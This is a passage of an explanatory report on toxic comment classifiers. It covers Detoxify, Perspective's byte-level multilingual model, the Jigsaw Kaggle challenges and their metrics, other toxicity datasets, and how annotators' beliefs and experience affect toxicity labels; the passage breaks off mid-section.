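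Detoxify, the open classifier behind the Parler scores quoted earlier, uses this method. Laura Hanu built it at Unitary, a content moderation company, and released it in 2020. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* page lists three versions. The "original" version is BERT fine-tuned on data from the 2018 challenge. The "unbiased" version starts from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with longer pre-training, and the "multilingual" version starts from XLM-RoBERTa, which covers 100 languages. These two versions use data from two later Jigsaw competitions. Researchers can load any of the three with one line of code, which probably explains much of Detoxify's popularity.

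A transformer can still depend heavily on a single word. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% for toxicity, while the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%.

### Perspective's multilingual model

BERT splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which works better for standard spelling than for deliberate misspellings, emojis or comments that mix languages. Perspective API also had a separate model for each language, so none was suited to a comment in two languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model with no vocabulary. Its input is the bytes that computers use to store text, one for an English letter and usually three or four for a Japanese character or an emoji.

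The design, called Charformer, groups the bytes into word-like pieces as part of its training. It works as follows:

1. Each byte gets a vector.
2. At every position, the model considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and combines the vectors in each block into one.
3. A small scoring function gives each block a number, and the model converts the four numbers into weights that add up to 1. It does this by dividing e<sup>s</sup> for each block, where s is the block's number, by the total for all four. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08, so the three-byte block counts most.
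4. The model adds up the four block vectors in these proportions.
5. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to a transformer.

Halving the length matters because a comment has several times as many bytes as words, and the computation a transformer needs grows quickly with the length of its input.

Lees and colleagues pre-trained the model on an equal mixture of multilingual web pages and a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, some of which Perspective's users had sent for scoring. They hid 15% of the text, in stretches averaging 20 bytes, and trained a second part of the network, the decoder, to fill the gaps. They removed the decoder for scoring, which made the model faster. They then fine-tuned the model on 38 million labelled records, mostly in English.

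They tested the result on comments from Perspective's own traffic in 12 languages, many of them translations, and compared it with a multilingual BERT that Jigsaw had pre-trained on the same private collection. The new model's average ROC AUC was 0.919, against 0.840 for BERT, but its advantage was mainly in languages other than English. In Japanese it scored 0.896 to BERT's 0.649. In English, BERT was slightly better, at 0.982 to 0.977, and Perspective's existing English model scored 0.974.

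It also handled disguised spelling better. Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with substitutes such as "4" or "@" for "a". A smaller version of the model outperformed the alternatives at every level of substitution, although every model got worse as more letters changed. The substitutions were random, so the test may not reflect the disguises people use to get past a filter.

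Jigsaw deployed the larger version on 9 December 2021 for ten languages new to Perspective. English and the other existing languages kept their old models, although Lees and colleagues planned to move them to the new one later. Researchers who scored English comments with Perspective around that time were therefore not using the model in the paper.

### The challenge and its labels

In December 2017 Jigsaw published a large set of labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages on Kaggle and invited entrants to build a classifier that beat Perspective's existing models. Jigsaw wanted separate scores for different kinds of toxicity, because a site may tolerate swearing but not threats. More than 4,500 teams took part.

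The training set had 159,571 comments and the scored test set 63,978, according to Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* dataset card. Each comment had a yes-or-no value for each of six labels, so one comment could be labeled obscene, an insult and a threat at the same time. The percentages in the table are based on van Aken and colleagues' counts of the comments with each label in the two sets combined.

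| Label | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| toxic | 21,384 | 9.6% |
| obscene | 12,140 | 5.4% |
| insult | 11,304 | 5.1% |
| identity_hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |
| severe_toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| threat | 689 | 0.3% |
| none of the six | 201,081 | 89.9% |

The first six rows add up to 49,596 labels on 22,468 comments, an average of 2.2 per labelled comment. The other labels are not strictly subtypes of "toxic", because annotators marked 1,084 comments (22,468 minus the 21,384 toxic ones) as, for example, obscene or insulting but not toxic.

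The exact meaning of the labels is uncertain. Apart from a general definition of a toxic comment, Jigsaw did not publish definitions of the six labels, as van Aken and colleagues point out. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) notes that the annotation procedure is not described either. Part of the procedure is known because Jigsaw's research page lists the competition data as the same dataset as the Wikipedia toxicity labels, which about 5,000 crowd workers produced. According to TensorFlow, whose library includes a copy of the data, each value records whether most annotators gave the comment that label. Entrants therefore trained on majority labels, although Wulczyn and colleagues had already found that training on the share of annotators who chose a label gave slightly better results.

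Some later researchers merged the six labels into one. Rastogi and colleagues and *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* both counted a comment as toxic if it had any of the six labels. This adds the 1,084 comments that Jigsaw's own "toxic" label leaves out, so two papers that report results on "the Kaggle toxic comments" may have used different targets.

### The leaked test data and the new metric

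Part of the contest's data was already public, presumably through the earlier release of the Wikipedia labels, so entrants could look up some of the answers instead of predicting them. Jigsaw had to collect and label comments for a new test set, and it extended the contest by a month, according to *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection*, an account by a member of a team that finished in the top 1%. The new comments differed somewhat from the training set, so teams could not be sure that an improvement on held-back training comments would carry over to the test. The team member calls this one of the biggest difficulties of the contest.

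On 30 January 2018 the organisers also changed how they scored the entries. They had been using log loss (also called cross-entropy), which depends on the exact value of each score. If a classifier gives a toxic comment 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If a team halves all its scores, that comment's score becomes 0.45 and its loss rises to 0.80, although the order of the comments is the same. Teams had started to rescale their scores to suit the test set, which improved their position in the competition without making their classifiers any better at distinguishing toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

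The replacement was the mean column-wise ROC AUC, where a column holds the scores for one label. For label k, let P<sub>k</sub> be the number of test comments that have the label and N<sub>k</sub> the number that do not. Then

AUC<sub>k</sub> = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (P<sub>k</sub> × N<sub>k</sub>)

and the final score is the average over the six labels:

final score = (AUC<sub>toxic</sub> + AUC<sub>severe_toxic</sub> + AUC<sub>obscene</sub> + AUC<sub>threat</sub> + AUC<sub>insult</sub> + AUC<sub>identity_hate</sub>) / 6.

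This metric depends only on how the scores rank the comments, so rescaling the scores no longer helped. It also didn't reward scores that were meaningful on their own, so an entry whose scores all lay between 0.01 and 0.02 could have won.

### How the top teams won, and by how much

The winning score was 0.9885. During the contest, Kaggle showed each team a public score from part of the test set, but it based the final ranking on a private score from the rest. The table gives private scores from *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection* and from *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, a slide deck by another team, Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues.

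| Entry or model | Private score |
|---|---|
| NB-SVM | 0.9821 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9835 |
| Single recurrent network (GRU) | 0.9857 |
| Final entry of Mulyukov's team, 1,074th place | 0.9858 |
| Best single model of the third-placed team | 0.9869 |
| Combination of about 35 models, top 1% | 0.9872 |
| Winning entry | 0.9885 |

The top teams relied on ensembles, which combine the scores of many classifiers. The team with about 35 models used a method called stacking. It split the training comments into ten parts, trained each model on nine of them and used it to score the tenth. It repeated this for each part, so every score came from a model that had not trained on that comment. The team then trained another model to combine these scores.

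An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. Van Aken and colleagues found that a recurrent network and a logistic regression on characters were about equally good at finding threats, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.67. Two GRU networks with different word vectors had a correlation of 0.92 on the same label, so combining them should add less. *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection* nevertheless reports that using different word vectors was very effective for building an ensemble. The two findings are compatible because the fourth decimal place decided medals in the contest, so even a small difference between models was useful.

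The winners also translated comments into French, German and Spanish and then back into English. This produces a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning, so the original label should still apply. In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, "I too agree with your suggestion thanks for taking this on" came back as "I also agree with your suggestion thank you for taking this". The winners added such paraphrases to the training set, and they also scored several versions of each test comment and averaged the results. Together, the two steps raised the score of one of their recurrent networks from 0.9862 to 0.9874.

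Translation is more useful when labelled comments are scarce. When Rastogi and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM on only 5% of their training comments, its F1 was 0.756. Adding paraphrases, made by translating comments into Spanish and back, raised it to 0.787, about halfway to the 0.816 it reached with the full training set. For logistic regression, the paraphrases closed only a quarter of the gap.

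The winners' last gain, from 0.9880 to 0.9885, came from pseudo-labelling. They used their classifier to predict labels for the test comments, added the comments and predicted labels to the training set, and trained again. This exposed the classifier to the test set's vocabulary and topics without revealing any true labels, which mattered because the replacement comments differed from the training set. A site could do the same with its own unlabelled comments, but would have to repeat the process as the discussion changed.

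The team in the top 1% wrote more than 400 lines of code to clean up misspellings, emojis and obscene drawings made of punctuation, and found that it made no real difference. The author says all the top teams had the same experience, but that seems too strong, since a gold medallist in the forum thread *Kaggle NLP Competition* lists text cleaning among the main ideas behind his team's result.

The winning entry scored 0.0064 higher than the NB-SVM. The NB-SVM put 1.79% of pairs in the wrong order and the winning entry 1.15%, so the winners removed about a third of the remaining errors. Whether that improvement justifies the extra complexity depends on the site. The NB-SVM trains quickly and is easy to run, while the winning entry needed many networks and several translations of each comment. The differences among the neural entries were smaller still, with only 0.0014 between 1,074th place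 and the top 1%. Simple models did need some care, as the first logistic regression that Mulyukov and colleagues tried scored only 0.9031.

These results date from early 2018, before BERT appeared and well before anyone could prompt a large language model to judge a comment, so they don't show which methods work best now. Even BERT improved scores on this test less than might be expected. Unitary reports a score of 0.98636 for the original version of Detoxify, which uses BERT. That is better than most single-model entries, but no better than the third-placed team's best recurrent network. By then the test could hardly distinguish stronger designs from weaker ones.

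### What a ROC AUC near 0.99 does not show

ROC AUC doesn't measure precision or recall at a particular threshold, and a site that flags comments needs to know both. The ensemble that van Aken and colleagues built had a ROC AUC of 0.983, but its precision averaged 0.74 and its recall 0.88. About a quarter of its flags for a typical label were wrong, even though the researchers had chosen each label's threshold to maximise F1.

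A classifier with a high ROC AUC can still raise many false alarms when harmless comments greatly outnumber toxic ones. Suppose that a classifier flags 88% of toxic comments and 3% of harmless ones, which is consistent with a ROC AUC of about 0.985. In 100,000 comments of which 10% are toxic, roughly the share in the challenge, it flags 8,800 toxic comments and 2,700 harmless ones, so its precision is 77%. If only 1% are toxic, which is closer to Wikipedia's ordinary discussions, it flags 880 toxic comments and 2,970 harmless ones. Precision falls to 23%, while the ROC AUC stays the same. The contest's scoring also didn't depend on the scale of the classifiers' scores, so its results don't justify 0.5 or any other fixed threshold. A site has to choose a threshold using its own labelled comments.

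The average over six labels can hide a weak result on one of them. A classifier with a ROC AUC of 0.995 on five labels and 0.956 on threats would also average 0.9885. Van Aken and colleagues report F1 separately for threats, and their models score from 0.67 to 0.74. The logistic regression on characters scores higher than any of the neural networks.

The score for threats is also imprecise, because there are few threats. If the 689 threats were spread evenly, the scored test set would contain about 200. Moving one threat from the top of a classifier's ranking to the bottom would lower the ROC AUC for threats by about 0.005 and the final score by 0.0008. The team in the top 1% missed a gold medal by 0.0002. Many places in the final ranking may therefore reflect luck with a few rare comments.

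A high score in the Kaggle challenge doesn't show how well a classifier would do on other sites or on subtler hostility. Both the training and test comments came from Wikipedia, and Unitary warns that Detoxify is likely to behave unexpectedly on comments from elsewhere. Lees and colleagues fine-tuned Perspective's new model to detect covert toxicity, such as microaggressions, which may contain no insulting words. The model had a ROC AUC of 0.977 on ordinary English comments but only 0.607 on this task, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The other models in the comparison did no better.

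Finally, a high score shows that a classifier agrees with the majority of annotators, but not necessarily with any one reader. In the test by Wulczyn and colleagues, a single annotator was much worse than the classifier at predicting the verdict of ten other annotators. A moderator who disagrees with a high-scoring classifier may be one of the many people who often disagree with the majority.

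## Which other datasets are used, and how do they differ?

Much of the field began with Wikipedia, but most datasets come from elsewhere. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (*Web(er) of Hate*, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or toxic text in 36 languages. Of these, 70 came from Twitter (now X), 15 from Facebook, 13 from news site comments and only three from Wikipedia comments. Wang and colleagues mention another review that covers 492 datasets.

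The datasets differ most in how researchers chose the comments. Abuse is rare in random samples from other sites, as it is on Wikipedia. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimated that each kind of abuse makes up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets. So most researchers look where they expect to find it. They searched for keywords for 73 of the 135 datasets, collected posts to particular pages or accounts for 26, and collected posts by particular users for 25. Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched Twitter for both hate-related terms and users. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, kept only tweets that contained a term from a list. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, used Perspective to find Wikipedia discussions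 that probably ended in an attack.

The table compares the Wikipedia attack labels with these datasets and three from Jigsaw. In most rows, the last column reflects how the data was collected, not how common abuse is on the site.

| Dataset and size | Source and language | How researchers picked the items | Question | Labels per item | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks, 115,737 | Wikipedia, English | Random sample, plus comments around blocks | Is it a personal attack? | 10 or more | 11.7% |
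| Civil Comments, 1.8 million | News sites, English | Archive of a closed platform | How toxic is it? | Mostly 3 to 10 | 8.0% |
| Jigsaw multilingual, 71,812 | Wikipedia, six languages | Talk-page archive | Is it toxic? | Several, merged by majority | Probably 23% in the test set |
| Jigsaw severity, about 14,000 | Wikipedia, English | Talk-page archive | Which of two is more toxic? | Often several per pair | None, only a ranking |
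| Waseem and Hovy, 16,914 | Twitter, English | Hate-related terms and users | Racist, sexist or neither? | 1 | 32% |
| Davidson and colleagues, 24,802 | Twitter, English | Terms from a hate-speech list | Hateful, offensive or neither? | 3 or more | 5% hateful, 76% offensive |
| Founta and colleagues, 80,000 | Twitter, English | 87.5% at random, 12.5% by tone and offensive words | Which of four labels fits? | 5 | At most about 3% of each kind in the random part |
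| Conversations Gone Awry, 1,270 conversations | Wikipedia, English | Perspective scores, then matched pairs | Does the last comment attack another participant? | 3 | 50% |

### Civil Comments

Civil Comments was a comment system for news sites, built by a startup in Portland, Oregon. Nieman Lab's *By crowdsourcing moderation duties, the startup Civil is working to improve comments* (2016) describes how it worked. Before posting, a reader had to rate two random comments by other people for quality and civility, and then say whether their own was civil. Staff reviewed any comment that readers repeatedly marked as uncivil. The company's chief executive estimated that the system had rejected only about 2% of comments. The system closed in December 2017, according to Coral's *Civil Comments*, and left a public archive of comments from about 50 English-language news sites, written between 2015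 and 2017.

Jigsaw then had crowd workers label the archive. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,804,875 comments, of which 8.00% were toxic. The workers could answer "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". This scale replaced the two healthy levels of the earlier Wikipedia scale with a single "Not Toxic" and added "Hard to Say" for workers who were unsure. According to TensorFlow, the workers saw replies without the comments they responded to.

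Sources disagree about how many people labelled each comment in the Civil Comments dataset. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) report ten, with over 100 for some comments, in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic* reports three to ten for most comments and up to thousands for a few. VentureBeat's account fits the data better, because Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* shows that the first comment in the training set has only four annotators.

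The Civil Comments dataset gives the share of annotators who rated each comment toxic, while the 2018 challenge used yes-or-no labels. Entrants in Jigsaw's 2019 Kaggle contest could train on these shares, but the contest counted a comment as toxic if its share was at least 0.5, so two of four annotators were enough. The contest's metric also measured unintended bias. Jigsaw later released the individual annotations, so researchers can choose another rule for labeling comments.

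The choice of cut-off matters most for the rarer labels. Duchêne and colleagues counted the comments with a value above 0.5 in the full set of almost two million, which includes the contest's test data. They found 159,782 toxic comments and 118,079 insults, but only 13 severely toxic comments, probably because more than half of the annotators would have had to choose "Very Toxic". The much smaller 2018 set has 1,962 severely toxic comments, so the label does not mean the same thing in both sets.

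The two sets also contain different kinds of toxicity. For every 100 toxic comments, the 2018 Wikipedia set has about 57 obscene ones, while Civil Comments has about 7. Insults are common in both. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia set can therefore rely more on swear words than one trained on Civil Comments. Civil Comments' review step may explain part of the difference, because people knew that other readers would rate their comments. However, the archive seems to include comments that failed review, since the release marks each one as approved or rejected.

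For 450,000 of the comments, crowd workers also recorded which groups the text mentioned. They chose from lists to answer questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", with similar questions about sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. This catches mentions that a search for identity terms would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". A model preselected some of the comments to include enough mentions of identity, so the subset probably overstates how often commenters discuss these groups. Annotators rated 28.4% of comments that mentioned homosexuality as toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women.

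### Tweets found by keyword

Waseem and Hovy's dataset is one of the earliest in wide use. According to Founta and colleagues, 12% of its tweets are labelled racist, 20% sexist and the rest normal. Waseem and Hovy searched for tweets by particular users as well as for particular terms, so a classifier might do well on this dataset by learning those users' favourite subjects or turns of phrase.

Davidson and colleagues started with terms that internet users had reported as hate speech to the website Hatebase. They searched Twitter for these terms, collected 85.4 million tweets from the 33,458 users they found, and drew a random 25,000 that contained a listed term. Crowd workers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither. They were given a definition of hate speech and told that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled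 hateful by most of their annotators, and 1.3% by all of them. The list also included words such as "bird" and "charlie", which brought in harmless tweets.

Every tweet in this dataset contains at least one listed term. The dataset therefore has many examples of slurs and everyday swearing, which help a classifier tell them apart, but few examples of hatred expressed in ordinary words and few ordinary harmless tweets. Davidson and colleagues' logistic regression found 61% of the hateful tweets. The hateful tweets it misclassified as harmless tended to contain no slur or swear word, such as one that denied anyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants the right to live in the United States. Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for hateful training examples that do not depend on particular keywords.

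Founta and colleagues relied much less on keywords. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017, removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets, and drew most of their 80,000 at random. They chose the other 10,000 or so by what they called "boosted" sampling, which selected tweets with at least one offensive word and a strongly negative tone, as measured by a sentiment program. They tested seven labels on a few hundred tweets and merged or removed the labels that crowd workers confused, which left four.

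This set provides a much better sample of harmless tweets for training a classifier, but its examples of abuse are still skewed. At a rate of 3%, the 70,000 random tweets would contain only about 2,100 examples of a given kind of abuse. Many of the other examples probably come from the boosted part, where every tweet contains an offensive word.

### Examples written to be hard

Another way to get unusual examples is to write them. For a dataset that Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021, trained annotators wrote texts meant to fool a hate speech classifier. The researchers retrained the classifier after each of several rounds, so the annotators had to find new weaknesses. The annotators also made small edits to existing texts, often to reverse the correct label. In an invented example, "immigrants are ruining this town" becomes "potholes are ruining this town". A classifier that relies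 on "ruining" will get one of the two wrong. The dataset has about 40,000 entries, 54% of them hateful.

ToxiGen, from 2022, contains about 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, generated by the language model GPT-3 and split roughly equally between toxic and harmless. To produce them, GPT-3 continued lists of hateful or harmless sentences about a group. For some of the statements, a classifier steered GPT-3 towards text that the classifier would misjudge. Few statements contain slurs, and each group appears in both halves, so neither swear words nor group names help a classifier much.

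Some datasets contain comments that annotators wrote or a language model generated. They include kinds of comments that keyword searches miss, but real commenters may write differently. Wang and colleagues count only ten datasets out of 135 that researchers wrote or generated.

### Languages other than English

Jigsaw's 2020 contest tested whether a classifier trained on English comments could detect toxicity in other languages. According to TensorFlow's *wikipedia_toxicity_subtypes*, the test set had 63,812 Wikipedia comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French, labelled by majority vote. A test file with exactly as many comments, in a larger collection on Hugging Face, is probably the same set, and 22.6% of its comments are toxic.

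Jigsaw also supplied 8,000 labelled comments for validation, which means checking a model before the test. *A Neighbourhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging* (2021) lists 2,500 in Italian, 2,500 in Spanish and 3,000 in Turkish. The contest provided no labelled comments in Portuguese, Russian or French before the test. A classifier could learn what an insult is from the English comments, but it had to learn the Russian words for one from another source, such as the unlabelled text used in pre-training or machine translations of the English comments.

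English still dominates the field. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications that covered 32 languages. English appeared more than a hundred times, while Greek, Urdu, Danish and Korean appeared a couple of times each. It is unclear whether this dominance is weakening. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Tonneau and colleagues that found the bias towards English diminishing, but Wang and colleagues found that the share of English datasets in their own sample was stable. They suggest that different search methods may explain the disagreement.

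Recent datasets add languages, but most are small. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a collection in fifteen languages, with 5,000 sentences for most of the first nine, split roughly equally between toxic and non-toxic. The 2018 English training set is about 32 times as large as each of these 5,000-sentence sets. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists a set of 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, which experts labelled for hate speech and moral categories. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) uses LtHate, a new Lithuanian corpus that records the target and level of hate, and RuToxic, a much larger Russian set of 163,187 comments, of which 19.25% are toxic.

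### Ranking comments by severity

For its fourth contest, in 2021–22, Jigsaw returned to English Wikipedia comments and asked annotators which of two comments was more toxic. Jigsaw explains in the contest description that people have different thresholds for calling a comment toxic, and that a majority vote discards information about these differences. A comparison removes the effect of each person's threshold. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether "this article is rubbish" is toxic but agree that "you are rubbish" is worse. Comparisons work less well when both comments are harmless, because people then often choose at random.

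A model turns such choices into a ranking by giving each comment a single score. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Toxic Comments Hunter*, describe a suitable training loss. If an annotator found comment A worse than comment B, and their scores are s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub>, then

loss = max(0, margin − (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)).

With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B give a loss of 0. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 are in the right order but too close together, so the loss is 0.1. If the scores are 0.4 and 0.7, the order is wrong and the loss is 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over all pairs. If annotators put A above B and B above C, the model learns to put A above C, even if nobody compared those two.

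Jigsaw judged the entries by how often their scores matched annotators' choices of the worse comment in each pair, using several hundred thousand judgements on about 14,000 comments. No entry could match every choice because annotators sometimes ordered the same pair differently. If two of three annotators thought one comment was worse, a model could match at most two of the three choices.

The contest had no training set, so entrants had to use older data. Wang and Zhu's best simple model agreed with 67% of the choices when they trained it on the 2018 Wikipedia labels and 64% with Civil Comments. Guessing would give 50%.

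Jigsaw also recommended Ruddit, a set of Reddit comments labelled in groups of four. Annotators picked the most and the least offensive comment in each group. This is efficient because the two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all but the middle two. Each comment gets a score from −1 to 1.

Other researchers have asked annotators to rate severity directly. Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings per comment on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". The median rating was the lowest level for 53% of comments and the highest for 1%. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which covers song lyrics, instead defines each level with written criteria. A single profanity is mild, a general threat is moderate, and incitement or explicit violence is severe. The labels therefore depend less on each annotator's threshold and more on the researchers'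 judgement.

### Datasets that keep the conversation

Most of these sets treat each comment as a separate text. Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict whether a civil discussion would turn hostile, so they needed whole conversations. They reconstructed about 50 million from Wikipedia's edit history and selected some in four steps:

1. They used Perspective to find conversations in which a comment scored at least 0.6 after a start where every comment scored below 0.4. For comparison, they found others in which every comment stayed below 0.4.
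2. Three crowd workers read each conversation of the first kind. The researchers kept the 14% in which all three saw a personal attack on another participant at the end.
3. Other workers checked that the conversations had started civilly, and that the comparison conversations stayed civil throughout.
4. The researchers paired each hostile conversation with a civil one from the same talk page, as close in time as possible.

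The final dataset has 1,270 conversations, or 635 pairs, with an average of 4.6 comments each. The pairing stops a classifier from succeeding just by learning that discussions of politics or religion often go wrong. It has to use other signs, such as a blunt opening question instead of a hedged remark. People who saw only the start of the conversations guessed which would turn hostile with 72% accuracy, against 50% by chance.

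In the first step, Perspective scored each comment by itself, so an attack that looks harmless out of context, such as a sarcastic "well done", would rarely have reached the crowd workers. The crowd workers saw the context, but most of the attacks they reviewed were recognisable without it.

The Contextual Abuse Dataset, which Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021, has about 25,000 Reddit entries that trained annotators labelled while reading the thread. The annotators also recorded whether each entry was abusive by itself or only in light of earlier messages. In a smaller dataset, annotators relabelled 9,969 comments from Civil Comments after seeing the previous comment. Researchers can compare these labels with the original ones to see what difference the context made.

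## What do the labels capture?

A toxicity label records how particular people answered a particular question about a comment, usually without seeing the rest of the discussion. The same comment can get a different label if the question, the people or the context changes. Developers use these labels to train and test classifiers, so a classifier that has learned one group's labeling habits will score well against more labels from that group.

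### The wording of the question

Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its instructions to annotators accept either. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a version of these instructions that researchers at Google and Jigsaw used to relabel some of the Civil Comments. In that version, a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave" or give up on sharing their perspective.

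The two wordings differ on comments that meet only one of the conditions. "This paragraph is crap, let's fix it together" is rude, but the person who wrote the paragraph may well stay. A courteous list of forty mistakes in a newcomer's first article may drive the newcomer away for good. Neither comment is toxic under the public definition, but both could be under the instructions. The word "otherwise" also allows a narrower reading, in which rudeness counts only when it drives people off. Annotators had to decide which reading was meant. Because they gave a single rating for both conditions, the labels don't show how many comments met only one.

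The choice of adjective also affects what people look for. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues recruited three groups of 100 people and asked what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". About 10% of the usable answers about "toxic" mentioned posts that were off-topic or not constructive, compared with 3% for "offensive" and none for "hateful". People also mentioned threats more often for "toxic".

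People who call a comment toxic don't necessarily want it removed. In the main survey, participants said they personally would not want to see only 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. When they did want to avoid a comment, they thought it should be banned for everyone about 70% of the time. A site that removes whatever annotators call toxic is therefore treating their judgments of toxicity as judgments about removal.

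### Do toxic comments drive people away?

The second half of Jigsaw's definition assumes that toxic comments make people leave. Evidence from Wikipedia supports this. Over half of the harassed editors in the Wikimedia Foundation's survey felt less motivated to contribute afterwards. Editors may misremember why they lost interest, but Smirnov and colleagues also linked toxic comments to lower activity, using records of what editors did.

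Hartmann and colleagues summarise an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, the number of adverts they saw and the amount of content they consumed. This suggests that the toxic posts had been holding their attention. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. That study is weaker evidence, because a contentious subject can attract both insults and replies.

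The findings are compatible because they concern different people and outcomes. The Wikipedia studies examine the voluntary work of people who were targets of abuse. Most people scrolling through a feed are onlookers, who can spend a long time watching a quarrel they would never join. Time on a site is also a poor measure of whether someone has left a particular discussion. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw's definition treats a reaction that depends on the reader as a property of the text. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it is also consistent with toxic comments regularly driving away their targets.

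Annotators only imagined whether a comment would make someone leave the discussion, and the datasets do not record whether anyone did. A researcher who finds that toxicity on a site has doubled therefore cannot conclude that more people are leaving.

### How beliefs and experience affect the answers

Annotators' beliefs can predict their ratings better than their demographic group does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained harmless swearing, five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, and five used African American English. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, such as whether hate speech does harm and whether racial inequality exists.

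People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between people. Ratings for racism were higher among people who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful (correlation 0.53) and lower among more conservative people (−0.44). Race made less difference. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, and their ratings for racism did not differ significantly.

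Conservative participants found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberal participants did, but found the swearing more offensive. An annotator pool with more conservatives would therefore label more swearing and less politely worded prejudice as toxic, though the overall share of toxic comments might hardly change.

These correlations are probably higher than they would be for single labels, because each person's score was an average over five posts, which reduces the effect of slips and moods. In a second study, closer to ordinary annotation, Sap and colleagues had 173 participants rate 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Again, people with more racist beliefs gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings.

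Sap and colleagues then compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different participants. On the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings by people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings by people low in them. The researchers take this as a sign that Perspective underestimates such posts as the first group does. The evidence is weak because both correlations are low, the difference between them narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Perspective's toxicity score isn't meant to measure racism.

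Raters' experience also affects their labels. Kumar and colleagues had each participant in their survey rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, then estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a toxic rating in two groups. The odds are the chance that a person calls a comment toxic divided by the chance that they do not. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that the comparison group calls 20% of comments toxic.

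| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 16% |

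Participants who had been targets of toxic comments tended to rate comments as more toxic, while those who had witnessed such comments tended to rate them as less toxic. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets feel for other victims, while witnesses get used to abuse or compare each comment with worse ones. But participants were asked about their experiences after rating the comments. Someone who had just called ten comments toxic may have been more likely to remember being a target, so the experience may not have caused the ratings. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between conservatives and liberals. The lack of a significant political difference is compatible with the findings of Sap and colleagues, since opposite reactions to swearing and prejudice could cancel out over a mixed set of comments.

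### Pools of annotators from one group

If annotators' identity affects their ratings, a dataset about a particular group might need annotators from that group. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 25,500 of the Civil Comments. A third mentioned LGBTQ people, a third African Americans and a third neither. Each comment received five ratings from each of three pools of annotators in the United States. One pool consisted of African Americans, one of LGBTQ people, and the control pool of people who were neither.

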